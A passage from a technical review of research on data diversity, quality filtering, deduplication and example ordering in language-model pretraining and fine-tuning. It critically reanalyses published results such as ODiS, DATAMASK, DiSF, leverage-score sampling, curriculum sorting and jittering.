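This is strong evidence against adding sources just for variety, but it does not show that variety is harmful. The researchers ranked the sources by performance, so every source they added was worse than those already in the mix. If 16 sources contribute equally, the best two supply only an eighth of the questions. The weaker sources could explain the entire loss. To isolate the effect of diversity, an experiment would have to mix sources that are equally good on their own.

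The ranking also favoured sources that resembled the tests. Guha and colleagues ranked programming sources by benchmarks that consist largely of competition problems, and one of the two best sources was a collection of competition problems. Choosing sources this way is a coarse version of what RDS+ does for individual examples. A narrow mix that does well on these benchmarks might do less well on other kinds of programming. Guha and colleagues' final model performed well on four benchmarks they had kept out of the selection process, but most of these test the same kinds of competition problems.

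They also found that enlarging the dataset by sampling up to 16 answers to each question from the teacher model improved performance substantially. Repeating questions in reasoning data can therefore help, as long as the answers differ.

### Training repeatedly on a small set

The answers may not even have to differ. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) compared many passes over a few reasoning traces with one pass over many, keeping the number of weight updates fixed. Each update used one example, so a model could make 51,200 updates by training once on 51,200 examples or 128 times on 400.

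They trained three models that had not been fine-tuned, using traces on maths, programming, instruction following and general conversation. They tested the models on two AIME competition exams and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives average accuracy after 51,200 updates.

| Passes | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
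| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Training Olmo3-7B for 128 passes over 400 examples beat one pass over 51,200 examples by 12 to 26 points, depending on the benchmark. The researchers used the learning rate that worked best for a single pass, so the learning rate cannot explain the gain. Models stopped improving at about the point where they could predict nearly every token of their training examples. The two Qwen models then got worse with further repetition, and Qwen3-4B lost most of its gain.

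Much of the benefit of extra passes comes from the model learning to finish its responses. A model that is still reasoning when it reaches the limit of 30,000 tokens gives no final answer, so its response counts as wrong. Olmo3-7B finished 24 per cent of its responses after one pass and 89 per cent after 32. After one pass it scored 11.5 per cent on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25 per cent, so it must have failed many questions because it never chose an option.

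Accuracy among finished responses, calculated by dividing average accuracy by the share of responses that finished, fell from about 72 per cent after one pass to about 44 per cent after 32. The gain in average accuracy is therefore not a direct measure of better reasoning. The fall does not show that repetition made the model worse at reasoning either, because a model that rarely finishes probably does so mainly on easy problems. Repetition may help less with ordinary instructions, because their responses are short enough that models easily learn to end them.

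That difference may explain an apparent conflict with the NovelSum study, in which sets of 100 examples, each copied 100 times, produced very poor models. The training data in that study were mostly ordinary conversations, and the varied sets were also used for three passes, so repetition would have helped less. The copied sets were also smaller than any in the repetition study, where the smallest had 200 examples.

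Kopiczko and colleagues did not test whether diversity matters, because their small sets were nested random subsets of a varied collection. The 400 examples probably included many subjects and styles of reasoning. A set of 400 similar algebra problems might have done much worse after 128 passes, and a deliberately varied set might have done better. The experiment therefore does not contradict Jung and colleagues' finding that 10,000 varied maths examples often beat 100,000 less varied ones.

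More distinct examples still helped under some conditions. In a separate experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on maths solutions written by Qwen3-8B. With 16 passes over the data, increasing the set from 400 to 1,600 examples raised accuracy from 26.1 to 35.5 per cent, though it also quadrupled the number of updates. With solutions from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase made almost no difference. Solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, and sometimes better. The researchers suggest this is because the wrong answers came from harder problems. If the result holds more widely, the risk that diverse selection will bring in errors matters less for reasoning traces than for short factual answers.

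Training repeatedly on the same examples makes very small training sets practical. This could make diverse selection more useful, because a random sample of 400 examples will miss many rare kinds of problem. Testing this would require training repeatedly on several narrow, several random and several deliberately diverse sets of 400 examples, all with similar quality and length.

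## Diversity and quality filtering in pretraining

Fine-tuning pools rarely exceed a few million examples, but pretraining pools are far larger. FineWeb, an open corpus of English web pages, contains 15 trillion tokens. Comparing every pair of documents in such a corpus is infeasible. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (Fan, Xian and colleagues, 2026) reports that greedy selection for one diversity score took up to 78 hours on about 100,000 documents. Methods for pretraining therefore work on small samples, split the corpus into batches, or approximate the score.

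Web text contains far more near-copies, advertisements and lists of addresses than instruction data does, so developers usually remove duplicates and filter for quality before they consider variety.

### The diversity coefficient

*Beyond Scale* (Miranda, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposed the diversity coefficient, an early attempt to measure the diversity of whole corpora. The coefficient compares batches of text instead of single documents.

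1. Draw random batches from the corpus.
2. Fine-tune the last layer of GPT-2, a small early language model, on each batch.
3. Let the model predict tokens in the batch, and average the squared gradient of their log-probability for each weight. The resulting list, called a Task2Vec embedding, shows which weights matter most for predicting that text.
4. Average the cosine distance between the embeddings of different batches.

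Patents had a diversity coefficient of 0.158, medical abstracts 0.168 and C4, a large web corpus, 0.237. A corpus made up almost entirely of one repeated token scored 0.053, and uniformly random tokens scored 0.404. Miranda and colleagues conclude that pretraining corpora are highly diverse because they score more than halfway to the score for random text. But random text is useless for training, and maximising the coefficient would make a corpus more like it.

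Comparing batches can also give a well-mixed corpus a lower diversity score, because every batch contains a bit of everything and so the batches resemble one another. The Pile, a corpus with many sources, scored 0.246, slightly below the 0.250 of the web pages that form one part of it. When the researchers drew each batch from only one of five sources, the score for the collection rose from 0.217 to 0.294.

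To test whether diversity helps, Miranda and colleagues trained models on patents, on medical abstracts and on an equal mixture of both, which had a diversity coefficient of 0.195. Within each comparison, the models had the same size and number of training tokens. Loss on two general web corpora fell as the coefficient rose, and they conclude that diversity caused the improvement. However, they trained many models on only three datasets. The mixture probably also shares more vocabulary with the web than either source does, so its relevance to the test corpora could explain the result. They did not compare a diverse selection with a random sample from the same pool.

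### Semantic deduplication

Developers usually find near-copies by fuzzy matching, which identifies documents that share many word sequences. Semantic deduplication instead removes documents whose embeddings are too close to another document's, so it can also catch paraphrases. In the maths and physics pages of the web corpus *CuraWeb* (2026), it found 682,400 duplicates that fuzzy matching had missed, raising the total to 1.65 million.

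Removing semantic duplicates does not necessarily produce a better model. Fan and colleagues applied semantic deduplication to FineWeb, and average accuracy on 12 benchmarks fell by about one point for both models they trained. The largest drop, about five points, was on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

The method seems to have removed good and poor documents alike, and it may also have removed useful restatements. Behnia and colleagues found that models trained on their artificial corpus recalled facts better in new contexts when they had learned those facts in varied contexts. Two articles about the same battle may have very similar embeddings, but the second can still help a model remember who won.

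### How quality filters narrow a corpus

The usual quality filter is a classifier. Developers train it to distinguish a small set of good reference texts from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages with the highest scores (*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, 2025). *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that the reference texts are unlikely to include every kind of good text. The classifier may therefore reject a good page because nothing like it was in the reference set.

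One widely used filter, DCLM-fastText, was trained with synthetic instruction data and popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations as its examples of good text. Another filter selects text for educational value, and the resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, contains a disproportionate amount of science, health and history.

Filters of this kind improve benchmark results, but *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* shows that they do not necessarily make a model better at predicting the reference texts. Filtered data may therefore be useful for some reason other than its resemblance to those texts. If so, a developer could recover some variety without losing the benefit of the filter.

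### Top-rated text and the worst model

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Best, Differently*, found that filtering too strictly can make a model worse. They rated documents on 11 criteria, including coherence, depth and factual accuracy, and used such ratings to make selections of 100 to 900 billion tokens from Nemotron-CC, a web corpus. They then trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from each selection. The model trained on the top-rated 100 billion tokens did worse than all those trained on samples from larger selections.

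The top-rated documents were also closer together in embedding space, so He and colleagues blame a lack of diversity. This is plausible, but documents from a broader range of ratings differ in other ways too. Extreme ratings are more likely to be mistakes, and the top-rated documents may be too specialised for a small model.

Their remedy, ODiS, uses principal component analysis to replace the correlated ratings with uncorrelated scores. For example, if depth and educational value vary equally and tend to rise together, the new scores are their sum and their difference. From the full set of 11 criteria, ODiS keeps the four components that account for the most variation, trains a small model to predict each one, and takes a quarter of the data from the documents that rank highest on each. The four selections overlap by only about 2 per cent.

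He and colleagues misleadingly describe the new scores as dimensions of quality. A document rated 5 for depth and 1 for educational value scores higher on depth minus educational value than one rated 5 for both. The direction of the subtraction is also arbitrary, so the same analysis could equally have favoured documents that are more educational than deep. If the first component gives positive weight to every rating, all the later ones must also subtract some ratings from others. These later components probably add more variety than quality.

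The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores because some of the published averages do not match them.

| Selection | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.2 |
| Highest average over four components, top 100 billion tokens | 60.0 |
| The same average, sampled from the top 700 billion tokens | 62.3 |
| Top documents on the first component | 57.1 |
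| Top documents on each of two components | 61.7 |
| Top documents on each of three components | 62.6 |
| Top documents on each of four components (ODiS) | 65.6 and 66.3 |
| Top documents on each of six components | 66.5 |

Broader sampling recovered most of the loss from selecting by average score but did not beat a random sample. Only selections from four or more components beat one. The paper gives two sets of results that differ by 0.7 points for what appears to be the same four-component setting, so smaller differences in the table may be noise. ODiS beat random selection by 2.4 to 3.1 points, well above that difference.

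### Optimising quality and diversity together

ODiS adds variety indirectly, whereas Fan and colleagues' DATAMASK includes a diversity score in its objective. They found that choosing FineWeb documents for quality made the selection more redundant, while choosing them for diversity let in a lot of low-quality text.

DATAMASK gives every document a number that controls its chance of selection. It draws 128 random subsets, scores each one, and adjusts the numbers to favour documents from subsets that scored above average. It repeats this up to about 10,000 times. A subset's score gives equal weight to quality, which is the sum of three classifiers' ratings, and diversity, which is the negative of the average similarity between selected documents.

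The method needs two compromises. It processes a million documents at a time, so it does not compare near-copies that fall in different groups. It also discards the worst 40 to 50 per cent of documents beforehand, because the diversity score would otherwise lead it to select extremely poor ones.

The researchers selected 1.5 trillion tokens, which they call FineWeb-Mask. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 400 billion tokens and another with 7 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. The larger model uses only some of its weights for each token. The table gives averages calculated from their individual benchmark scores, with and without TriviaQA.

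| Training data | 1.5B, all 12 | 1.5B, without TriviaQA | 7B, all 12 | 7B, without TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 44.9 | 45.8 | 51.1 | 50.8 |
| Semantically deduplicated FineWeb | 43.8 | 45.0 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 46.8 | 47.7 | 51.5 | 51.6 |
| FineWebPro (refined text) | 47.2 | 48.0 | 51.4 | 51.6 |
| FineWeb filtered with DCLM-fastText | 46.8 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 52.0 |
| FineWeb-Mask | 48.1 | 48.1 | 52.6 | 51.8 |

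FineWeb-Mask beat raw FineWeb by 3.2 points with the smaller model and 1.5 with the larger one. Fan and colleagues report a gain of 1.9 for the larger model, but the average they give for FineWeb is lower than the average of its individual scores.

FineWeb-Mask beat the best alternative by only 0.9 and 0.4 points on the two models, and nearly all of that lead came from TriviaQA. Without that benchmark, it was level with FineWebPro on the smaller model and slightly behind the DCLM filter on the larger one. One of DATAMASK's three quality ratings favours pages similar to those cited in Wikipedia, which may explain the gain in factual knowledge better than diversity does.

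A fairer test keeps the same three ratings and removes the diversity score. The resulting model beat FineWeb-Edu but did worse than models trained on the best joint selections, so diversity seems to have contributed something. Average similarity helped as a diversity score, but the score from an earlier method called DiSF made the results worse.

Fan and colleagues also argue that the benefit of quality filtering fades during long training. In a deliberately repetitive pool of about 500 billion tokens, the top 20 per cent by quality gave an early lead, but raw data soon caught up. Training used 400 billion tokens, so the model saw the filtered data about four times and the raw data less than once, which makes the comparison not quite fair to filtering. The comparison with DATAMASK is more convincing, because its selection was the same size as the filtered set and did better.

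### Even eigenvalues

DiSF had looked more successful on another corpus. Fan, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Combatting Dimensional Collapse in LLM Pre-training Data via Diversified File Selection*. They observed that filters based on resemblance to Wikipedia and books select texts whose embeddings vary in only a few directions. DiSF aims for equal variation in every direction. At each step, it adds the file that minimises the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix. This is close to maximising the Vendi score of order 2.

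DiSF selected 1.5 per cent of the 590 million files in the SlimPajama corpus, about 9 billion tokens. A model with 1.1 billion weights was trained on 50 billion tokens, more than five passes over the selection. It averaged 45.2 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 42.9 for a random selection of the same share of files. Selecting evenly by several quality ratings gave 44.8, so most of the gain was available without a diversity score.

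With a smaller model, accuracy peaked when DiSF kept 3 per cent of the files. As it kept more, accuracy fell towards the level of training on the whole corpus, as one would expect, because a larger selection is more like the whole corpus.

DiSF picks only about 15 files from each batch of 1,024 and considers each batch separately. If a page has thousands of near-copies across the corpus, DiSF can select a copy from many of the batches, so its advantage is unlikely to come from thorough deduplication. It may come from giving unusual kinds of text a larger share of the training data.

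### Leverage score sampling

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, describe a faster method based on the determinant. Let $\phi(x)$ be the embedding of document $x$, scaled to length 1, and let $n$ be the number of documents selected so far. The leverage score of a candidate $z$ is

$$\ell(z) = \phi(z)^{\top}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in S}\phi(x)\phi(x)^{\top} + \varepsilon I\right)^{-1}\phi(z) = \sum_i \frac{(v_i \cdot \phi(z))^2}{\lambda_i + \varepsilon}$$

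Here $v_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the averaged matrix, as in the shortcut for the Vendi score, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the current selection lies along its eigenvector. The score divides by the eigenvalues, so it is high for a document that lies along directions where the selection has little.

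Suppose 90 per cent of the selected documents are recipes with the embedding (1, 0) and 10 per cent are about chess with the embedding (0, 1). Ignoring $\varepsilon$, another recipe scores 1/0.9, or 1.1, while another chess document scores 1/0.1, or 10. A document halfway between the two scores 5.6.

Ma and colleagues prove that adding the candidate with the highest leverage score increases the determinant of the matrix the most. All candidates in a step share the same matrix, so scoring them is quick. Selecting data from one web crawl took about three hours, compared with 217 hours for DiSF.

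They tested the method on about 200 billion tokens of web text, after basic cleaning and deduplication but without a quality filter. They trained models with 1.1 billion weights on 60 billion tokens from each selection. Accuracy in the table is the average over seven language benchmarks. Density sampling favours sparse regions of the pool, and DSIR favours text that resembles Wikipedia and books.

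| Selection | Vendi score, 40% selected | Accuracy, 40% selected | Accuracy, 50% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage scores | 203.8 | 48.91 | 48.17 |
| DiSF | 186.6 | 48.35 | 47.83 |
| DCLM-fastText quality filter | 178.9 | 50.21 | not reported |
| Density sampling | 177.8 | 47.98 | 47.51 |
| Random | 168.1 | 47.66 | 47.66 |
| DSIR | 167.7 | 44.84 | 46.86 |

Leverage sampling also scored highest on six other diversity measures, although one of these, the entropy of the eigenvalues, is just the logarithm of the Vendi score.

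The paper's headline accuracy gain of up to 1.31 points is its lead over DSIR at 50 per cent selection. Leverage sampling beat a random sample by 1.25 points at 40 per cent selection and by 0.51 at 50 per cent. If each benchmark has about 1,000 questions, each average has a standard error of nearly 0.6 points, so the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

The quality filter beat leverage sampling by 1.3 points. Its selection also had a higher Vendi score than the random sample, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that quality filters cause diversity to collapse. A filter can apparently exclude some subjects and still leave a selection whose embeddings are more spread out, perhaps because it also removes a lot of repetitive, low-quality text.

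Ma and colleagues base their case against the filter mainly on computer code. They measured how many bits per byte models needed to encode solutions to programming problems (fewer is better). Models trained only on web text needed 2.56 with leverage sampling, 2.67 with the quality filter and 2.73 with random selection. Adding 30 per cent dedicated code reduced these to 0.62, 0.64 and 0.64 but did not change the order. The filtered data still gave slightly better results than the random sample, although Ma and colleagues say that filtering caused a collapse. These results show that the filter helped less with code than with language.

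Selecting for diversity may be most useful where there is no good quality score. Using leverage sampling for the code and filtered web text for the rest reduced bits per byte, relative to using randomly selected code, by 3.9 per cent at 50 per cent selection and by 1.9 per cent at 40 per cent.

### A wider vocabulary in French

Estève, Servan and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler kind of diversity in *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model*. They pretrained French versions of ModernBERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words. Each dataset contained the same 105 million randomly chosen words, plus either random sentences or sentences that raised the entropy of the vocabulary. They trained all these models with the same amount of compute.

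The models trained on diverse data had a clearly higher training loss. A wider and more even vocabulary is harder to predict, so the higher loss does not mean that they learned less. After full fine-tuning on six tasks at three dataset sizes, these models did better in eight comparisons and worse in eight, with two ties. They did better mostly with the smallest datasets and worse mostly with the largest. A model trained on only the initial 105 million words did nearly as well on most of the tasks, which suggests that the tasks were not very sensitive to pretraining data.

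The differences were clearer when the researchers froze the pretrained model and trained only a small classifier on top of it. They report results on two tasks, both of which involve labelling the words in a sentence.

| Approximate dataset size | MultiATIS++, random | MultiATIS++, diverse | MEDIA, random | MEDIA, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million words | 80.2 | 84.3 | 51.9 | 61.5 |
| 240 million words | 84.4 | 86.4 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
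| 400 million words | 84.0 | 84.5 | 60.3 | 59.1 |

The advantage on MEDIA shrinks from almost ten points to two and then reverses. Diverse selection helped when the dataset was small, but a larger random sample probably contained enough rare words. Estève and colleagues chose these two tasks because both showed marked improvements, so the results do not represent all six tasks.

### Variety, duplicates and filter bias

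Diverse selection may help because variety is valuable in itself, because it removes near-duplicates, or because it restores good text that a quality filter rejected. Most of these experiments can't separate the three explanations.

Filter bias is the most likely explanation for much of the ODiS result, because the narrowest selections did worse than a random sample and broader sampling recovered most of the loss. It can't explain the gain from leverage sampling, which started from text without a quality filter. That gain could still come from removing repetition, because the pool had been through ordinary but not semantic deduplication, and a method that favours rare directions will select fewer paraphrases of common pages.

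A direct test would deduplicate a pool semantically, then compare a diverse selection from it with a random sample of the same size. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) comes close to this. It semantically deduplicated a corpus about manufacturing, then pruned it further with D4, a method that removes redundant documents and diversifies the rest. The further pruning brought no extra gain, but the paper tested it on only one benchmark and for only 12,500 training steps. The FineWeb results show that removing near-duplicates does not reliably help either.

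Variety also seems to matter less than quality when good text is scarce. In experiments on German, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that several passes over a small subset selected for quality beat one pass over a larger, less filtered mixture at every model size and token budget tested. The experiments don't show whether a more varied subset of equal quality would have done better.

The balance may change with scale. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), more capable models produce the same gradients for a text and its paraphrases, so a paraphrase that gives a small model new information may be a duplicate for a large one. Larger corpora also contain more paraphrases. Most of the models in these experiments have fewer than 2 billion weights, so the results may understate how much redundancy harms the largest models.

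## Using diversity to order training examples

After selecting a training set, a developer still has to order the examples. The usual choice is a random shuffle, but there are two main alternatives. One is to sort the whole run by a diversity score, so that repetitive texts come first and texts with a rich vocabulary come last. The other is to keep each stretch of training mixed, so that the examples used for each update differ from each other.

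### Sorting by lexical diversity

Curriculum learning means training on examples from easy to hard. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models to test it in pretraining. They ordered web documents by six measures of difficulty, including two lexical diversity scores, compression ratio and MTLD. MTLD is the average number of words a text runs before its type-token ratio drops to a fixed level. Both scores measure variety within one document, so sorting by them does not change the diversity of the training set as a whole.

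The main models had 0.5 billion weights and trained on 10 billion tokens. Five of the six orders beat a shuffle of the same data for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, but most of their lead had gone by the end of training. Ordering by MTLD did best: its peak accuracy on eight benchmarks was 1.8 per cent above the shuffle's peak, and it needed 17.9 per cent fewer steps.

Most of these gains are in speed, but one variant had a more lasting effect. When the researchers followed the 10 billion sorted tokens with 10 billion shuffled ones, the model finished 2.6 per cent ahead of one trained only on shuffled data. The lead was 2.0 per cent for a model with 3 billion weights.

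A sorted run that peaks early has used only part of the data by then, so the peak may come from which examples it used and not from their order. To separate the two, the researchers trained new models on shuffled copies of the data used before the peak in three of their sorted runs. These models beat the random baseline but did worse than the sorted runs, so selection and order both seem to have helped. The comparison somewhat favours sorting, because the researchers chose the cut-off where the sorted run had done best.

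For MTLD, the selection effect left out the most lexically diverse documents, and leaving them out helped. This is some evidence against the view that more diverse data improves training. The two-stage result is consistent with this, since the lead grew from 2.6 to 3.5 per cent when the shuffled stage began from the sorted run's best checkpoint instead of its last.

Small differences in the average score mean little, because a model with 0.5 billion weights, trained on 10 billion tokens, scored below the rate of guessing on three of the eight benchmarks. The researchers repeated six of their settings and the gains held up, but strict sorting by MTLD was not one of the six. The paper also describes sorting documents in ascending order for every score. If it uses the standard compression ratio, which is high for repetitive text, sorting by compression ratio puts the least repetitive documents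 first, while sorting by MTLD puts the most repetitive first. These orders are nearly opposite, so starting with easy text would not explain why both helped.

### Sorting also rearranges the subjects

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained much smaller models for much longer. They trained models from the Pythia family, which was designed for studying training, on 300 billion tokens each from the Pile. One of their orders sorts passages by verb variation, the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs. A passage with 100 verbs, 40 of them different, scores 4. A vocabulary list of 400 different verbs scores 20, and the top of the ranking contained such lists.

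In the smallest models, shuffled data led to noisier gradients than the sorted orders did. It also led the output layer to deteriorate late in training, a problem the sorted orders largely avoided. These differences had mostly disappeared at 410 million weights, and a comparison at 1 billion showed no sign of them.

The effects on grammar were mixed. For two of the constructions tested, the table shows the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

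| Weights | Questions with a missing object: sorted | Shuffled | Superlative quantifiers: sorted | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 54.6 | 42.4 | 31.4 | 61.9 |
| 31 million | 74.2 | 55.5 | 47.4 | 63.1 |
| 70 million | 77.5 | 63.9 | 71.5 | 75.5 |
| 160 million | 76.2 | 75.0 | 77.6 | 95.3 |
| 410 million | 82.2 | 83.7 | 86.6 | 85.6 |

Elgaar and Amiri emphasise the average gain of about 9 points on the first construction. On the second, sorting by verb variation lowered scores by an average of 13 points, which they do not discuss. With a model size of 410 million weights, the order of the training examples made little difference on either construction.

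This does not directly contradict the gains that Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues found in larger models. Their 3-billion-weight model trained on about 13 tokens per weight, while the 410-million-weight Pythia model trained on more than 700, so an early advantage had much more time to fade in the Pythia run.

Sorting a mixed corpus also changes when each subject appears. Computer code contains few recognisable verbs, so a run sorted by verb variation starts with a lot of code and moves towards general web pages. The benefit could come from that schedule rather than from verb variation. Elgaar and Amiri also trained a 31-million-weight model in the reverse order, and much of the accuracy advantage disappeared. But this also reversed the schedule of subjects, so the result shows only that direction matters. They suggest sorting within each source, which would keep the mix of subjects steady during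 training.

### What a uniform batch does to the gradient

Training normally updates a model's weights once per batch, often hundreds of examples, using the sum or average of their gradients. The average gradient of a random batch is a rough estimate of the gradient for the whole dataset. When the examples are sorted, each batch contains neighbours in the ranking. If they are also alike in content, their gradients point in similar directions, and the step is fitted mostly to one kind of example.

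Yin, Pananjady and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Diversity*, measure how much gradients differ. For $n$ examples with gradients $g_1, \dots, g_n$, the gradient diversity is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert^2}{\left\lVert \sum_i g_i \right\rVert^2}$$

In *GIFT* (2026), $\Delta$ is $1/n$ for identical gradients and 1 for perpendicular ones. If two bread recipes each have the gradient (1, 0) and two proofs each have the gradient (0, 1), the squared lengths add up to 4. The gradients sum to (2, 2), whose squared length is 8, so $\Delta$ is 4/8, or 0.5. Multiplying by $n$ gives 2, the number of distinct kinds of example. The Vendi score treats opposite gradients as duplicates, but here they cancel in the denominator, so $\Delta$ can rise above 1 without limit.

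Yin and colleagues prove that $n\Delta$ limits how large a batch can usefully be. Suppose training one example at a time reaches an error of $\epsilon$ after a certain number of gradient computations. Training in batches of up to $\delta n\Delta + 1$ then reaches an error of at most $(1 + \delta/2)\epsilon$ after the same number of computations. If $n\Delta$ never falls below 1,000, batches of 501 raise the error by at most 25 per cent and need 501 times fewer updates. The benefit is speed, because many processors can share a large batch. *DIVEBATCH* (2025) applies the result by adjusting the batch size during training.

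They also prove a result about generalisation. Below a similar limit on batch size, replacing one training example changes the final model no more than it would if the model were trained on one example at a time. This stability limits the gap between training and test loss. The theorem shows only that varied gradients let a developer use larger batches without losing this protection, not that more variety improves the model. It also assumes random batches, so it doesn't cover training runs that sort the examples.

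### Jittering

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*, nevertheless cite this work when they argue that uniform batches cause overfitting. Their remedy, jittering, cuts a sorted list into windows and shuffles each window separately. With 12 texts ranked from 1 to 12 and windows of four, the result might be

3, 1, 4, 2 | 6, 8, 5, 7 | 12, 9, 11, 10

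The run still moves from low scores to high ones, but neighbouring texts have less similar scores. Dai and colleagues combine jittering with two other orders. Folding goes through the full range several times, and in this example each pass takes every third text: 1, 4, 7, 10 | 2, 5, 8, 11 | 3, 6, 9, 12. Zig-zag reverses every second pass to avoid sudden jumps: 1, 4, 7, 10 | 11, 8, 5, 2 | 3, 6, 9, 12.

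They pretrained models with 160 million weights on a billion tokens from each of two web corpora, and fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion weights on maths and on code. The table gives average accuracy.

| Order | FineWeb-Edu | QuRatedPajama | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.09 | 35.60 | 1.30 | 55.47 |
| Sorted | 37.61 | 36.12 | 1.78 | 58.30 |
| Sorted, jittered | 38.20 | 36.46 | 1.78 | 59.50 |
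| Folded | 38.12 | 36.62 | 2.42 | 60.90 |
| Folded, jittered | 38.25 | 36.85 | 2.74 | 60.96 |
| Zig-zag | 38.29 | 36.74 | 2.69 | 60.11 |
| Zig-zag, jittered | 38.32 | 36.88 | 2.76 | 61.34 |

Jittering never lowered the average, but most of the gains are tiny, and the results are for the best of several window sizes. Picking the best of several noisy results would produce small gains even if jittering did nothing. The code results are noisier, since the paper gives 58.30 for the sorted order in this comparison and 56.15 in another.

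It is also doubtful that local diversity explains the gains. Dai and colleagues sort by existing ratings of quality or difficulty, and two pages with the same educational rating can cover unrelated topics, such as bread and contract law, so the sorted batches may already have been varied. The jitter window for the plain sorted order was 5,000 examples, at most about 0.5 per cent of the pretraining data, so a jittered batch still had a very narrow range of ratings. The paper doesn't report how similar the gradients within a batch were.

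In another experiment, they shuffled the FineWeb-Edu data but put the lowest-rated tenth first and the highest-rated tenth last. This scored 38.28, about the same as the jittered orders, so most of the advantage over random order may come from finishing on good text rather than from how the rest is arranged.

For their most direct evidence on generalisation, Dai and colleagues added random noise to the weights of trained models. Accuracy fell more slowly in models trained with jittering, which they take as a sign of better generalisation. This evidence is still indirect, and the benchmark gains are a better guide to the size of the benefit. Their full method, which combines several of these ideas, raised a 1.7-billion-weight model's score from 47.7 to 50.1 per cent after training on 50 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They do not report the same run without jittering, so jittering's contribution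 at this scale is unknown.

*Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) describes a way to mix content instead of ratings. The method builds easy-to-hard batches within clusters, then swaps the last eight examples of a batch with the last eight from another batch that has similar difficulty and length but comes mainly from a different cluster.

### Interleaving in multilingual fine-tuning

In *LangGPS*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on 98,000 instructions in 31 languages. They scored each example by how clearly the model's internal representation separates it from examples in other languages, and divided the data into ten equal groups by this score. To build their balanced order, they repeatedly took one example from each group and shuffled the ten. The table gives the average over six benchmarks, calculated from the individual results.

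| Order | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.8 | 43.8 |
| Least to most separable | 38.2 | 42.0 |
| Most to least separable | 37.3 | 41.2 |
| Balanced | 39.2 | 45.6 |

The balanced order beat the random one in 10 of the 12 individual results. But a random order is already nearly balanced, because a random batch of 16 examples, the size used here, misses only about two of the ten groups on average. Filling those gaps seems unlikely to have raised LLaMA's score on XStoryCloze, a test of choosing between two story endings, from 56.8 to 68.8 per cent. The scoring counts a response as wrong unless it names the correct option and no other, so a change in how the model phrases its answers could have a large effect on its score. In another experiment in the same paper, a model scored only 13 per cent on this test, where guessing would give 50.

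### Batches that repel similar examples

A developer can also build varied batches directly. In *Determinantal Point Processes for Mini-Batch Diversification*, Zhang, Kjellström and Mandt (2017) draw each batch from a k-DPP, which makes similar examples unlikely to appear together. Suppose a dataset has 90 identical recipes and 10 identical chess problems, with a similarity of 0 between the two kinds, and each batch holds two examples. A random batch consists of two recipes about 81 per cent of the time, while the k-DPP always picks one recipe and one chess problem.

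This raises chess from a tenth of the training to half, and it also makes the batches vary less from one to the next. The developer can undo the change in mixture by giving the recipe's gradient a weight of 0.9 and the chess problem's a weight of 0.1. Every batch then gives exactly the gradient of the full dataset, with no sampling noise.

Zhang, Öztireli and colleagues (2018) later showed, in *Active Mini-Batch Sampling using Repulsive Point Processes*, that gradient noise falls for a broader class of methods that keep similar examples apart, including some that take much less computation. Bardenet, Ghosh and Lin (2021), in *Determinantal point processes based on orthogonal polynomials for sampling minibatches in SGD*, constructed a process for which the variance of the gradient falls faster with batch size than under uniform sampling. These are theorems about how accurately a batch estimates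 the full gradient. They imply that training can be steadier or faster, but not that the model will do better on new data. Yin and colleagues cite evidence that larger batches, which also reduce the noise, lead to models that generalise worse.

Both papers on repulsive batches that include training results report faster training and better final models, but neither tested large language models. Zhang, Kjellström and Mandt found that the version with corrected weights, which keeps the original mixture, performed worse in practice than the uncorrected one. Much of the improvement in accuracy may therefore come from giving rare examples more weight. A developer can do that once, when selecting the data, without the computation needed to assemble repulsive batches. For a million examples and batches of 256, exact k-DPP sampling takes on the order of 17 trillion steps per batch, although faster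 approximations exist.
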